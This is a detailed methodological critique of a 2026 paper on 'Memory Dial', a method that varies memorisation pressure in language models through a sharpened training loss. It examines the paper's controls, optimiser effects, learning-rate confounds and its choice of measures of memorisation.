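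Unseen accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points between α = 0 and α = 1 in each of the 30 combinations, with small decreases in 22 of them. The losses for GPT-2 Small followed the same pattern, falling from 2.41 to 1.74 on seen items but only from 2.58 to 2.56 on unseen ones. The two losses began to diverge about halfway through training. When Zhang and Emami extended training on ARC to 2,000 steps, seen accuracy still increased with α and unseen accuracy stayed stable.

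They also conclude that frequent sequences are easier to memorise than rare ones. To test this, they sorted passages of ordinary training text into three equal groups by how common their tokens were in the corpus. They gave GPT-2 Small the first 32 tokens of each passage and measured its loss on the next 16.

| Tokens in the passage | Loss at α = 0 | Loss at α = 0.8 | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
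| Most common | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Middle group | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
| Rarest | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

These figures only weakly support the conclusion. The passages are grouped by how common their words are, not by how many times the model read them. Text made of common words is easier to predict even for a model that has never trained on it, and the test included no unseen passages to separate this effect from memorisation. The rarest group improved most as α rose, and the middle group had a lower loss than the most common one at both settings.

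A related test used passages that occurred only once in the training text, with no benchmark items inserted. The loss fell from 3.42 at α = 0 to 2.94 at α = 0.6. Testing unseen passages from the same sources would show whether the model had memorised these texts or had become better at predicting all such text. GPT-2 Small's truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose from 32.4% to 41.7% over the same range of α. Zhang and Emami attribute this mainly to better recall of facts from training, but the test doesn't compare seen and unseen questions, so it also can't distinguish memorisation from general improvement.

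### What the difference in differences estimates

Zhang and Emami report both seen and unseen scores for GPT-2 Small on ARC-Easy, which is enough to calculate a difference in differences.

| Accuracy (%) | α = 0 | α = 0.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen items | 63.5 | 73.2 | +9.7 |
| Unseen items | 63.2 | 64.8 | +1.6 |
| Seen-unseen gap | 0.3 | 8.4 | +8.1 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the gap grew by 9.7 − 1.6 = 8.1 points. It grew by 6.6 points at 0.05, 7.3 at 0.2 and 6.1 at 0.5. On the Turkish and Chinese versions of COPA, it grew by 6.8 and 6.9 points at a temperature of 0.1.

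Exposure raises the score by an estimated 8.1 points more at α = 0.6 than at α = 0, which is the interaction between pressure and exposure. This would equal the memorisation effect at α = 0.6 only if standard training had produced no memorisation. The estimate also assumes parallel trends, that is, that without exposure, raising α would have changed scores on the 50 seen items by the same 1.6 points as on the unseen ones.

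A two-by-two design removes the need for this assumption. The researcher trains models with and without the inserted items, at low and high α, and scores every model on the same 50 items. The table's first row repeats the reported accuracies, and the second row's are invented.

| Accuracy on the same 50 items (%) | α = 0 | α = 0.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in training (reported) | 63.5 | 73.2 | +9.7 |
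| Items left out (invented) | 62.0 | 65.0 | +3.0 |
| Effect of exposure | 1.5 | 8.2 | +6.7 |

In this example, the sharper loss raises scores on the 50 items by 3 points even when the model hasn't trained on them. The interaction is therefore 6.7 points instead of 8.1. Exposure has an effect of 1.5 points under standard training, but the reported gap is only 0.3 because the seen items are slightly harder. The researcher could also score all four models on the unseen items to measure any spillover and subtract it.

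The clean runs would have ordinary text in place of the inserted items. Zhang and Emami report one to two hours of training per run for GPT-2 Small, so three clean runs at each of two α values would take only 6 to 12 hours in total.

These clean runs are especially important because of one of their own tests, which evaluated GPT-2 Small on OpenBookQA without inserting any benchmark items but still divided the results into seen and unseen. Between α = 0 and α = 0.6, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 67.0% on "seen" items and from 58.7% to 59.5% on unseen items. It is unclear what "seen" means here, since the corpus was supposed to exclude benchmark data. If the model had trained on neither group, then changing the loss alone raised accuracy by 7.9 points on one group and 0.8 on the other, and the similar result on ARC-Easy might have little to do with exposure. If the "seen" items did appear in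 the training text, the result would be evidence of memorisation, but the test would not be free of exposure.

### How often did the models see each item?

Eight inserted examples in each of 449 steps make 3,592 presentations. That is about 72 per item if each run used the 50 seen items of one benchmark, or about 14 if it used all 250 from the five benchmarks. The paper doesn't make clear which the researchers used.

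The reported computing time suggests that the benchmarks share runs. If they do, each model needs 18 runs, covering six α values with three seeds each, and the stated times add up to between 770 and 1,030 GPU-hours for all six models. Separate runs for each benchmark would take five times as long. Zhang and Emami report a total of "a few hundred GPU-hours", which is much closer to the figure for shared runs.

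The researchers also give two settings that could change how many times each seen item was presented. The "leak" probability of 0.75 controls how often training draws on the seen items, and the repeat factor is 4. If only three-quarters of the training steps included seen items, there would be fewer presentations. If training went through a list containing each item four times and then stopped, each item would appear only four times.

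| Reading of the settings | Per item, one benchmark | Per item, all five |
|---|---|---|
| Eight seen items in every step | 72 | 14 |
| Eight seen items in 75% of steps | 54 | 11 |
| One pass through a list with four copies of each | 4 | 4 |

The first reading best fits the stated batch size. Despite the ambiguity, α values can still be compared as long as the same items appear at the same steps in each run. Fixing the random draws as well as the settings would guarantee this, because the training program samples seen items at random.

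Whether the benchmarks shared a run could also matter because, as Schwarzschild and colleagues found, the other records in training can affect how well a model remembers a given one. Codes that appeared twice showed clear signs of memorisation when the same run contained other codes repeated up to 64 times, but no signs when every code appeared only twice. The mixed runs also contained more coded emails in total, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible.

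### Why is there no gap under standard training?

At α = 0, GPT-2 Small scored only 0.3 points higher on the seen ARC-Easy items than on the unseen ones. Bordt and colleagues' 124-million-parameter model had a gap of 6 points after 4 copies and 15 after 12. We should therefore expect a gap of at least several points under any reading of Memory Dial's settings. In Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment with exact copies of MuSR items, 40 presentations produced gaps of 24 to 34 points. The Memory Dial models also had little time to forget the seen items, because they trained on them in a short run and were tested at the end of it.

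A low learning rate may be part of the reason. Bordt and colleagues took their model settings from the GPT-3 paper. Zhang and colleagues largely did the same for OPT, and their 125-million-parameter model had a peak learning rate of 0.0006, 12 times the peak in Memory Dial. But seen items made up half of every Memory Dial batch, so they had far more influence on each update than a benchmark question has among hundreds of thousands of tokens of web text.

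The seen items might also have been harder than the unseen ones, which would hide some memorisation. With only 50 items, a difference of several points could easily arise by chance, but a difference of 15 or more is unlikely. The same coincidence would have had to happen on the Turkish and Chinese versions of COPA, where the gaps at α = 0 were 0.2 and 0.3 points. Alternatively, the inserted items may have been formatted differently from the test, so that the model remembered the text without using it to choose an answer. This is consistent with the loss at α = 0, which was already 0.17 lower on seen items than on unseen ones.

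The steady increase in seen accuracy with α in the sweep depends on a starting point with almost no measurable memorisation, which nobody has yet explained. If standard training had already raised seen accuracy to 80% or 90%, as the results of Bordt and colleagues suggest it can after dozens of copies, α could not have raised it much further. Publishing each item's answers, its number of presentations and a clean model's score would let others test the explanations above.

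### Inconsistencies and stated limits

GPT-2 Small's unseen accuracy at α = 0 is 45.8% on ARC in the main comparison of all six models and 63.2% on ARC-Easy in the temperature sweep. The ARC figure may be lower because it includes the harder ARC-Challenge questions, but that can't explain a similar difference on OpenBookQA, where unseen accuracy is 41.8% in the main comparison and 58.7% in the test without inserted items. A different scoring rule might explain both differences, but the figures shouldn't be combined until the researchers clarify how they obtained them.

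Only one of the 12 seen accuracies in the ARC-Easy temperature sweep is also possible with the stated 50 items and three seeds. An average accuracy over that many items and seeds has to be a multiple of two-thirds of a point, so it can be 63.3% or 64.0% but not 63.5%. The sweep may have used more items or seeds than the main description gives, in which case the estimate of 8.1 points comes from a different set-up.

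Zhang and Emami (2026) state in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* accompanying their published paper that all their results include a mean and standard deviation over three seeds. But they give no standard deviations for the ARC-Easy sweep, the 30 unseen accuracies or the GPT-2 Small losses, so readers can't judge how much those results vary between runs.

Zhang and Emami acknowledge that most of their tests use English and multiple-choice questions, that they tried few combinations of α and τ, and that they measured memorisation only through the models' behaviour. They also note that α adds to the pressure standard training already applies, so α = 0 doesn't mean no memorisation. They don't claim to separate memorisation cleanly from a model's other abilities.

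The paper appeared in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. The published abstract describes the models as "identical in architecture, data, and optimization", while the preprint's describes them as "identical in architecture and training setup (within each sweep)". The preprint's wording is safer, although α changes the loss function, which is part of the training set-up.

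## Is optimisation still constant when the training loss changes?

Two training runs with the same settings can still train a model differently. Zhang and Emami used the same optimiser, learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of steps for every value of α in Memory Dial, and concluded that the models differ only in memorisation pressure. But these settings determine how the optimiser turns gradients into updates, and α changes the gradients. Training is effectively equal only if the updates are also comparable in size and the models learn ordinary text at the same rate.

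The distinction matters because larger updates can increase memorisation without changing the loss function. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on mathematics problems at a learning rate of 0.000002 had not memorised all their training data after ten passes. They memorised faster at 0.0002 than at 0.00005, the peak rate in Memory Dial. In *TRAP*, higher learning rates led to more memorisation even when runs were compared at the same training loss, so faster progress does not fully explain the effect.

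Zhang and Emami found that training time varied by no more than 2% across values of α, which rules out extra computation. Similar training times don't show that the updates were the same size, because a step takes the same time however far it moves the parameters.

### The gradient of the mixed loss

The standard loss for a correct token y is

−log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σ exp(z(w))

Its derivative with respect to the logit z(v) is p(v) − 1 if v is the correct token and p(v) if it is any other token. Training therefore raises the correct logit in proportion to the probability that the model gave to wrong tokens. In the sharpened loss every logit appears as z/τ, so the chain rule adds a factor of 1/τ. The gradient of the mixture is

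∂L/∂z(v) = (1 − α) × [p(v) − 1(v = y)] + (α/τ) × [p_τ(v) − 1(v = y)]

where 1(v = y) equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. With τ at 0.1, the coefficients of the two terms are 1 − α and 10α. The table also gives the final loss on seen items for GPT-2 Small.

| α | Standard coefficient | Sharpened coefficient | Sum | Sharpened share of the sum | Loss on seen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
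| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 2.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 71% | 2.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 87% | 2.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 94% | 1.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 8.2 | 98% | 1.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.74 |

### What AdamW does with a larger gradient

Under plain gradient descent, a gradient ten times larger produces an update ten times larger. AdamW behaves differently because it builds on an optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed to ignore the gradient's overall scale. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Apart from a correction early in training, its update is

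−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient grows tenfold, m grows tenfold and v a hundredfold, so the ratio stays the same. The rise in the coefficient sum from 1 to 10 therefore does not enlarge the updates by itself.

The size of an update still depends on how consistent successive gradients are. When they point the same way, m/√v is close to 1 in size, and when they cancel out, it is close to 0. A sharper loss could make the gradients from recurring items more consistent, which would enlarge the updates at an unchanged learning rate, or more erratic, which would shrink them. Zhang and Emami report no update sizes, so it is unknown whether the updates grew or shrank.

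Adam cancels a common scale, so the balance between the two terms should matter more than their sum. The steady fall in loss in the table is therefore surprising. The sharpened share jumps to 71% at α = 0.2, yet the loss on seen items falls by only 0.10. Between α = 0.8 and α = 1, the share barely changes and the loss falls by 0.15. This pattern could still occur with Adam, because the coefficients are only part of the gradient and the terms in brackets depend on each prediction. But it looks more like what plain gradient descent would produce. A log of gradients and updates would help to explain it.

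### Ten times the output weights

At α = 1 only the sharpened loss remains. A language model computes its logits by multiplying an internal vector h by a matrix of output weights W, so dividing the logits by 0.1 gives

Wh / 0.1 = (10W)h

The sharpened loss is therefore the standard loss of a model whose output weights are ten times larger. AdamW updates the stored matrix W at its usual pace, so 10W moves ten times as far. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) gives the general rule that, under Adam, multiplying a layer's output by 10 has exactly the same effect throughout training as making its initial weights and learning rate ten times larger. Under plain gradient descent, the learning rate would have to be 100 times larger. For the output weights, Memory Dial's peak learning rate of 0.00005 thus corresponds to 0.0005 in ordinary training.

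Training with α = 1 still differs from ordinary training at ten times the learning rate. The equivalent output weights also start ten times larger, so each update changes them by about the same proportion as before. The other layers keep their learning rate, but any change in h now shifts the logits inside the loss by ten times as much. The effective learning rate is therefore about the same as before if measured by how far the stored weights move per step, but about ten times higher if measured by how far the logits inside the loss move.

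Changing the loss also changes the starting point. If an existing model gives the correct one of two tokens a probability of 27%, sharpening reduces that probability to 0.005%. A model that was reasonably calibrated under the standard loss therefore starts the run at α = 1 extremely overconfident under the new loss, and part of its early training goes into correcting that.

Three details complicate the equivalence:

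- GPT-2 and OPT use one matrix both to represent input tokens and to compute logits (tied embeddings). Enlarging it tenfold would also enlarge the inputs, so the equivalent ordinary model would have to divide its input vectors by ten. TinyLLaMA has separate matrices and avoids this problem.
- Weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate, so if that rate is ten times larger for the output weights, their decay constant must be ten times smaller to compensate. In Memory Dial this hardly matters, because weight decay removes less than 0.02% of a weight over 449 steps.
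- Gradient clipping scales a gradient down when its total length exceeds a limit, here 1.0. Suppose two batches have gradients of length 0.4 and 2 under the standard loss. Clipping leaves the first alone and cuts the second to 1. If both gradients were ten times longer, clipping would cut both to 1, and the two batches would count equally in Adam's averages. Clipping can therefore turn a difference in scale into a difference in how much each batch matters.

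When α is between 0 and 1, the loss combines two temperatures, so no single rescaling of the weights and learning rate reproduces it.

### What is known about temperature in training

In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) studied this question for classifiers of images and film reviews. They showed that early training under plain gradient descent depends on an effective learning rate of ηβ², where β = 1/τ. One factor of β comes from the gradient and the other from the scaling of the logits, so at a temperature of 0.1 the effective rate is 100 times the nominal one, as in *Tensor Programs V*. They plotted training curves against ηβ² multiplied by time and found that those with the same initial scaled logits coincided early on and separated later.

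They then searched for the best learning rate at each temperature in an image classifier and found that it was proportional to 1/β. At a temperature of 0.1, the best rate would be about a tenth of the usual one. Temperature also strongly affected accuracy on new data, which they attributed to the course of training rather than to the confidence of the final model. They mostly trained networks from scratch with other optimisers, so the figures don't transfer directly to fine-tuning GPT-2 with AdamW. But the result is a reason to doubt that one learning rate suits every α.

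*Tensor Programs V* offers some contrary evidence. In a random search of 467 runs on a small version of GPT-3, the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights mattered most, and output temperature seemed to have a negligible effect on performance. But the search covered only temperatures from 0.25 to 4, started from random weights, and did not measure memorisation.

### Where the push is strongest

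Zhang and Emami explain the effect of α as a "rich-get-richer" process in which the sharpened term gives stronger updates to predictions that are already confident, so repeated items keep pulling further ahead. This explanation can be checked against the gradient. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the correct token's logit exceeds the other's by d. The upward push on the correct token's logit is then 1/(1 + e^d) under the standard loss and 10/(1 + e^(10d)) under the sharpened one.

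| Lead of the correct token | Its probability | Push at α = 0 | Push at α = 0.6 | Push at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.48 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| −1 | 27% | 0.73 | 6.3 | 10 |

The push is strongest where the model is wrong and almost disappears once the correct token is clearly ahead. The wrong prediction in the bottom row gets 2.7 times the push of the correct one in the top row at α = 0, and 58 times at α = 0.6. The sharpened push exceeds the standard one only when the correct token's probability is below about 58%. Adam's rescaling can't reverse this order because it doesn't change the relative weight of tokens within a batch.

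Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and Emami say that the sharpened loss penalises low-confidence predictions more heavily, which agrees with the calculation. This suggests a different explanation for the selective effect. A sharper loss magnifies errors on all text, but passages of ordinary text rarely repeat, and the corrections from one may conflict with those from others. The seen items repeat many times, so the model can keep correcting the same errors until it gives the right answer the highest probability. The earlier finding that passages with the rarest words improved most as α rose fits this explanation better than the rich-get-richer one.

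The two explanations predict different results for individual items. If the loss mainly corrects errors, the gains should be concentrated on tokens the α = 0 model predicts wrongly or barely gets right, and the lead should grow little on tokens it already predicts well. A researcher could check this by sorting the seen items by the correct answer's lead at α = 0, using separate seeds for the sorting and the comparison.

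### Is α only a temperature?

One objection is that α is only an indirect way of lowering the training temperature. Zhang and Emami tested this by training GPT-2 Small with a single-temperature loss at four temperatures, without mixing in the standard loss and with all other settings unchanged. The last two rows give the ARC-Easy results for Memory Dial at τ = 0.1. Memory Dial's first setting is ordinary training at a temperature of 1.

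| Training loss | ARC-Easy seen (%) | ARC-Easy unseen (%) | Gap | PiQA seen (%) | PiQA unseen (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 65.1 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 1.7 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 4.1 | 72.4 | 68.6 | 3.8 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 67.4 | 62.0 | 5.4 | 73.0 | 67.9 | 5.1 |
| Temperature 0.05 | 66.9 | 61.3 | 5.6 | 72.1 | 67.2 | 4.9 |
| Memory Dial, α = 0 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 0.3 | | | |
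| Memory Dial, α = 0.6 | 73.2 | 64.8 | 8.4 | | | |

None of the four temperatures matches Memory Dial at α = 0.6 on ARC-Easy. The best scores 5.8 points lower on seen items, or about three of the 50, and 2.8 points lower on unseen items. Zhang and Emami also point out that seen accuracy does not rise steadily as the temperature falls. Their evidence is a drop of 0.5 points on ARC-Easy, which is less than one answer in 150 (50 items across three seeds), and a drop of 0.9 points on PiQA. The seen-unseen gap on ARC-Easy grows at every step from temperature 1 to 0.05, so training with a single low temperature also produces some of the effect.

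The baseline shows that, at this learning rate, using α = 0.6 is not equivalent to choosing one of these four temperatures. A single temperature might still do as well with a learning rate that suits it. If the best learning rate is lower at lower temperatures, as Agarwala and colleagues found in their classifier, a fixed rate puts the lowest temperatures at a disadvantage. Steps that are too large could explain the decline in unseen accuracy from 63.4% to 61.3%, and Zhang and Emami mention occasional mild instability in Memory Dial itself at a temperature of 0.05.

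The baseline result is also hard to reconcile with the main results. At α = 1 and τ = 0.1, Memory Dial's loss is identical to the single-temperature loss at 0.1, so the two should give the same scores apart from random variation. That would put α = 1 at 67.4% on seen ARC-Easy items, well below the 73.2% at α = 0.6. But in the main comparison, seen accuracy for GPT-2 Small keeps rising up to α = 1. The scoring or the items may have differed between the two experiments. Running α = 0.6, α = 1 and the baseline in the same experiment would resolve the discrepancy.

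Even a perfect baseline of this kind would not show that optimisation was constant, because it compares two ways of sharpening the loss. The main claim is about the difference between a sharpened loss and the standard one.

### Repeating the sweep at other learning rates

Comparing against clean models at every α removes any general improvement on the seen items, but not this confound. If larger effective updates strengthen the effect of each exposure, the difference appears in the memorisation effect itself. The remedy is to vary the optimisation deliberately.

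The most informative addition would be to run both the standard loss and α = 0.6 at several learning rates, for example from 0.00001 to 0.0005. With five rates, three seeds and a clean model for every run, this would take 60 runs, or about 60 to 120 GPU-hours for GPT-2 Small at the reported training times. If the standard loss at some higher rate gives the same memorisation effect and the same performance on other text, sharpening is not needed to explain the result. If models trained with α = 0.6 memorise more at every level of performance on other text, the form of the loss has an effect beyond that of the learning rate.

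Training for longer at the original learning rate is a poor substitute for changing the rate. In one experiment in *TRAP*, a run with a low learning rate went through the data for 129 epochs (complete passes) without memorising a rare group of training examples. After 24 epochs at the usual rate, the model gave the secret details in those examples a probability thousands of times higher than a reference model did. The experiment used only one seed, but it suggests that many small steps don't always produce as much memorisation as fewer large ones.

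Results from other areas show that using the same learning rate for every method can make comparisons misleading. *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control* (2026) compares ways of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Within a tenfold range of learning rates, the estimated difference between two methods varied by an order of magnitude. Across the rates, accuracy varied by 19.8 points for the standard method and by 49.5 points for a selective one. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) finds that several kinds of adapter reach similar peak performance when each has a suitable learning rate, although the best rates can differ by more than a factor of ten.

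### Tuning each loss equally

A researcher can find the best learning rate for each loss instead of using one rate for all of them. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) argues that a fair comparison has to include the effort spent on this search, since a method can look better merely because its developers tried more settings. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) carefully tuned ten optimisers and compared them at the end of training. Earlier work had reported that alternatives to AdamW trained models 1.4 to 2 times faster, but with proper tuning the speedup fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

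Each loss should get the same number of trial runs and an equally wide range of learning rates. If the best rate lies at the edge of the range, the search has to continue past it. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), an adapter method did best at 0.001, the highest rate initially tested, at all three sizes. When the researchers added two higher rates, 0.003 did better at two of the sizes. All three runs of the largest size failed at 0.01.

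The criterion for choosing the learning rate matters more in a memorisation experiment than in an ordinary benchmark. Choosing the rate with the highest score on seen items would select for memorisation and inflate the result. It is better to choose the rate that performs best on a third set of items, kept out of both training and the final comparison. This search can take a lot of compute. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) involved 2,900 models and about 30,000 GPU-hours. For a short fine-tuning run on a small model, the search is feasible.

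Tuning the learning rate for each loss compares the losses at their best, while a sweep over fixed learning rates shows the effect of changing only the loss. Reporting the results at every rate allows both comparisons.

### Matching the updates or the fit

Another control equalises the size of the updates directly. Agarwal, Anil and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates*, developed a method called grafting, which takes the length of each step from one optimiser and its direction from another:

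new parameters = old parameters + (‖a‖ / ‖b‖) × b

Here a is the update that supplies the length, b the update that supplies the direction, and ‖·‖ the length of an update. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, the optimiser AdaGrad reached 65.3% accuracy. It reached 73.7% when it kept its own directions but used the step lengths of gradient descent with momentum. Gradient descent with momentum fell from 75.4% to 65.0% when it used AdaGrad's step lengths. Step length therefore explained most of the difference in accuracy between the two optimisers.

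The same method would work for two losses. At each step, the researcher would compute one update from the standard loss and another from Memory Dial's, then apply the second, rescaled to the length of the first. This needs a second gradient calculation and a second set of running averages. Matching the lengths separately for each layer also prevents α from shifting the updates towards particular layers. A simpler first step is to record the update lengths in ordinary runs, because AdamW may already keep them similar. Updates of equal length can still change the predictions by different amounts, so grafting controls only one aspect of optimisation.

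Matching the loss on unseen items is a check on general learning. Memory Dial seems to pass it already, as the unseen loss hardly changed across the sweep. But *TRAP* shows that models with an equal fit can memorise different amounts. In one set of medical cases, after the training loss had reached zero in every run, memorisation scores at the lowest and highest learning rates still differed by 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was about 0.1 or less when the score compared each model with a reference model trained at the same learning rate.

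Enough training at α = 1 should also raise the unseen loss under the standard measure. Suppose that one of two tokens is correct 80% of the time. Both losses are lowest when the model's probabilities match that frequency, but the sharpened loss calculates those probabilities at a temperature of 0.1. At the ordinary temperature, the same logits give the more common token a probability of only 53%, and the average standard loss is 0.65 instead of 0.50. Memory Dial shows no such rise, perhaps because 449 small steps are too few. In longer runs, researchers could choose the best evaluation temperature for each model on separate text before comparing the losses.

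Whole training curves give more information than final scores. If a higher α merely speeds up training, its runs should pass through the same combinations of seen and unseen scores as the standard runs, only sooner. Plotting one score against the other at each checkpoint would show whether they do. In Zhang and Emami's 2,000-step runs on ARC, the standard model never caught up with the others. A further comparison would check whether the standard model had, by step 2,000, reached the seen score that the α = 1 model had at step 449.

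### What a claim about pressure can mean

A higher learning rate can push a model to fit its training items, just as a sharper loss does, so it also counts as memorisation pressure. If α worked entirely through the effective learning rate, Memory Dial would still vary this pressure and could still show that models with the same exposure memorise different amounts. It would not show that sharpening the loss has a special role, or that the models are optimised identically.

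The narrower claim that the shape of the loss itself matters is supported only if the effect persists across learning rates and with matched update sizes. Until someone runs those controls, it is more accurate to say that α raises memorisation under these optimiser settings than that it changes only memorisation.

The learning rate can also affect comparisons between model sizes. Zhang and Emami trained all six models at a learning rate of 0.00005 and found that the larger ones responded more strongly to α. *Tensor Programs V* reports that in conventionally configured Transformers, the architecture behind these models, the best rate for a small model can make a large one fail to learn. In *TRAP*'s experiments on student essays, the largest model memorised most when all sizes shared a learning rate, and least when it had a lower rate than the others. A larger response to α could therefore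 reflect how well the shared rate suits each model, as well as the model's capacity to memorise. Repeating the sweep at several rates for each size would separate these two effects.

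## Which measures of performance show memorisation reliably?

No single measure shows memorisation reliably. The loss on the correct answer can reveal memorisation after few exposures, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to memory. Accuracy and exact reproduction are easier to interpret, but they can miss memorisation that is clear in the loss. An experiment therefore needs a main measure, chosen before anyone sees the results, and a second measure on a different scale.

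### Five measures

| Measure | Effect of memorising the seen items | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on multiple choice | Rises on seen items | Guessing, a preference for one answer label, practice with the format |
| Loss on the correct answer | Falls on seen items | Length and wording of the answer, better general prediction, overconfidence |
| Perplexity | Falls on seen items | The same things as loss |
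| Exact reproduction | The model completes more seen items word for word | Length of the prompt and passage, predictable text, sampling settings |
| Verified generated answers | The model solves more seen problems | Sampling settings, limits on length, errors in the scoring program |

Accuracy changes only when the correct answer becomes more probable than the alternatives, so it can stay the same while the loss falls. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and a wrong one 4%. After training on the item, it gives them 6% and 8%. The wrong answer also becomes more probable because the model has learned what answers in this benchmark look like. The loss on the correct answer has fallen by 1.1, but the model still chooses the wrong one.

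Exact reproduction is a stricter test of memorisation than loss. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues found that four copies of a Wikipedia passage in the training data significantly lowered the loss on it for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The model's ability to continue passages word for word differed only at 16 copies. Loss was also more informative than accuracy on test sets where the models already chose nearly all the right answers, because it measured how strongly the models preferred those answers.

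Accuracy can even be lower on seen items than on unseen ones if the test format differs from the training format. Wei and colleagues found this when they inserted some WinoGrande items as sentences with the blank filled in and others as multiple-choice questions, then tested the models in the other format. For items inserted as multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell further as the number of copies rose. A researcher should therefore score the items in both the exact form used in training and the benchmark's usual form.

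### Floors, ceilings and scale

Accuracy has less room to rise near 100%. Log-odds, defined as log(p / (1 − p)) for an accuracy p, are one way to allow for this. An increase of 0.5 in log-odds raises accuracy from 50% to 62%, but from 90% to only 94%. In the invented example below, a change in training raises the log-odds for both sets of items by 0.5.

| | Before (%) | After (%) | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
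|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen items | 90.0 | 93.7 | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Unseen items | 50.0 | 62.2 | +12.2 | +0.5 |
| Difference in differences | | | −8.5 | 0 |

The change in training seems to weaken memorisation when accuracy is measured in percentage points, but it makes no difference when accuracy is measured in log-odds. If two sets of items start at different levels of accuracy, their trends generally can't be parallel on both scales.

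The choice between percentage points and log-odds also affects comparisons between models. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, going from 12 copies to 32 raised accuracy by 24 points for the smallest model and 10 for the largest. The rises are much more similar in log-odds, at 1.15 and 0.89, because the largest model was already closer to the maximum accuracy. Memory Dial's result on ARC-Easy depends less on the scale, since its seen and unseen accuracies were almost equal at the start. Its difference in differences of 8.1 points corresponds to 0.38 in log-odds.

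Log-odds are infinite at accuracies of 0% and 100%, and they do not correct for guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers on a four-choice test and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. A model that knows only 20% of the answers would therefore have an expected accuracy of 40%.

Perplexity exaggerates differences between high losses. Losses of 2.0 and 2.2 differ by 1.6 in perplexity, while losses of 4.0 and 4.2 differ by 12.1. If all text becomes easier to predict, the perplexity gap can shrink even though the difference in loss stays the same. The ratio of the two perplexities avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference in loss.

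Researchers also need to state whether a loss is a total or an average. Zhang and Emami give losses of about 32 for 16-token passages in one test and about 3.4 in a similar test of passages that occur once. The first is probably a total, or about 2 per token, and the second an average, but they don't specify.

The main measure should depend on the question. A researcher who wants to know how much contamination inflates a benchmark score should use the benchmark's own metric, usually accuracy in percentage points. Average loss per token on the correct answer is better for finding out whether a model retains anything from the items. In each case, the other measure can be secondary. If the two disagree, the researcher should report both, along with the clean model's scores. The researcher should choose the main measure in advance because, with five measures and several scales, one may well show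 an effect by chance.

### Memory Dial's conflicting perplexity gaps

Zhang and Emami report GPT-2 Small's final losses on seen and unseen items at each value of α. If these losses are averages per token, their exponentials are the perplexities. The last column shows the perplexity gap that they report separately for the same model on SWAG, a four-choice test of what is likely to happen next in a described scene.

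| α | Seen loss | Unseen loss | Perplexity gap implied by the losses | Perplexity gap reported on SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.41 | 2.58 | 2.1 | 5.70 |
| 0.2 | 2.31 | 2.58 | 3.1 | 4.86 |
| 0.4 | 2.12 | 2.57 | 4.7 | 4.02 |
| 0.6 | 1.99 | 2.56 | 5.6 | 3.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.89 | 2.56 | 6.3 | 3.43 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 2.56 | 7.2 | 0.58 |

Both gaps are unseen perplexity minus seen perplexity. Memorising the seen items lowers their perplexity, which widens the gap if unseen perplexity stays the same. The gap implied by the losses does widen, but the gap on SWAG shrinks. Zhang and Emami interpret the smaller gap as stronger memorisation, which is the reverse of what their definition implies.

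The perplexity gap between seen and unseen SWAG items could have shrunk because perplexity rose on seen items, fell on unseen items, or fell on both. The paper reports only the difference, so readers can't tell which happened. The meaning of "seen" is also unclear here, because SWAG is not among the five benchmarks with inserted items. Accuracy on SWAG doesn't help either, since it stayed between 28% and 31%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

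One possible cause is a temperature mismatch. At α = 1, training uses only probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, but an evaluation would normally use 1. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and at the training temperature the model gives the correct one a probability of 95% on a seen item and 73% on an unseen item. At a temperature of 1, the same logits give 57% and 52%, and the perplexity gap falls from 0.32 to 0.16. With a full vocabulary, the gap could grow or shrink, because both perplexities could become very large.

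The point at which the gap fell offers some support for this explanation. The SWAG gap was still 2.53 at α = 0.9 and dropped to 0.58 at α = 1, where the standard loss disappears and nothing in training keeps the probabilities accurate at a temperature of 1.

Two other results suggest that the probabilities did not become much flatter. Flatter probabilities should have raised the unseen loss at α = 1, assuming that Zhang and Emami measured it at a temperature of 1, but it stayed at 2.56. They should also have made sampled text more varied. When Zhang and Emami sampled ten continuations of each of eight prompts at a temperature of 0.8, the continuations became more alike as α rose. Their average word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, increased from 0.37 at α = 0 to 0.53 at α = 1.

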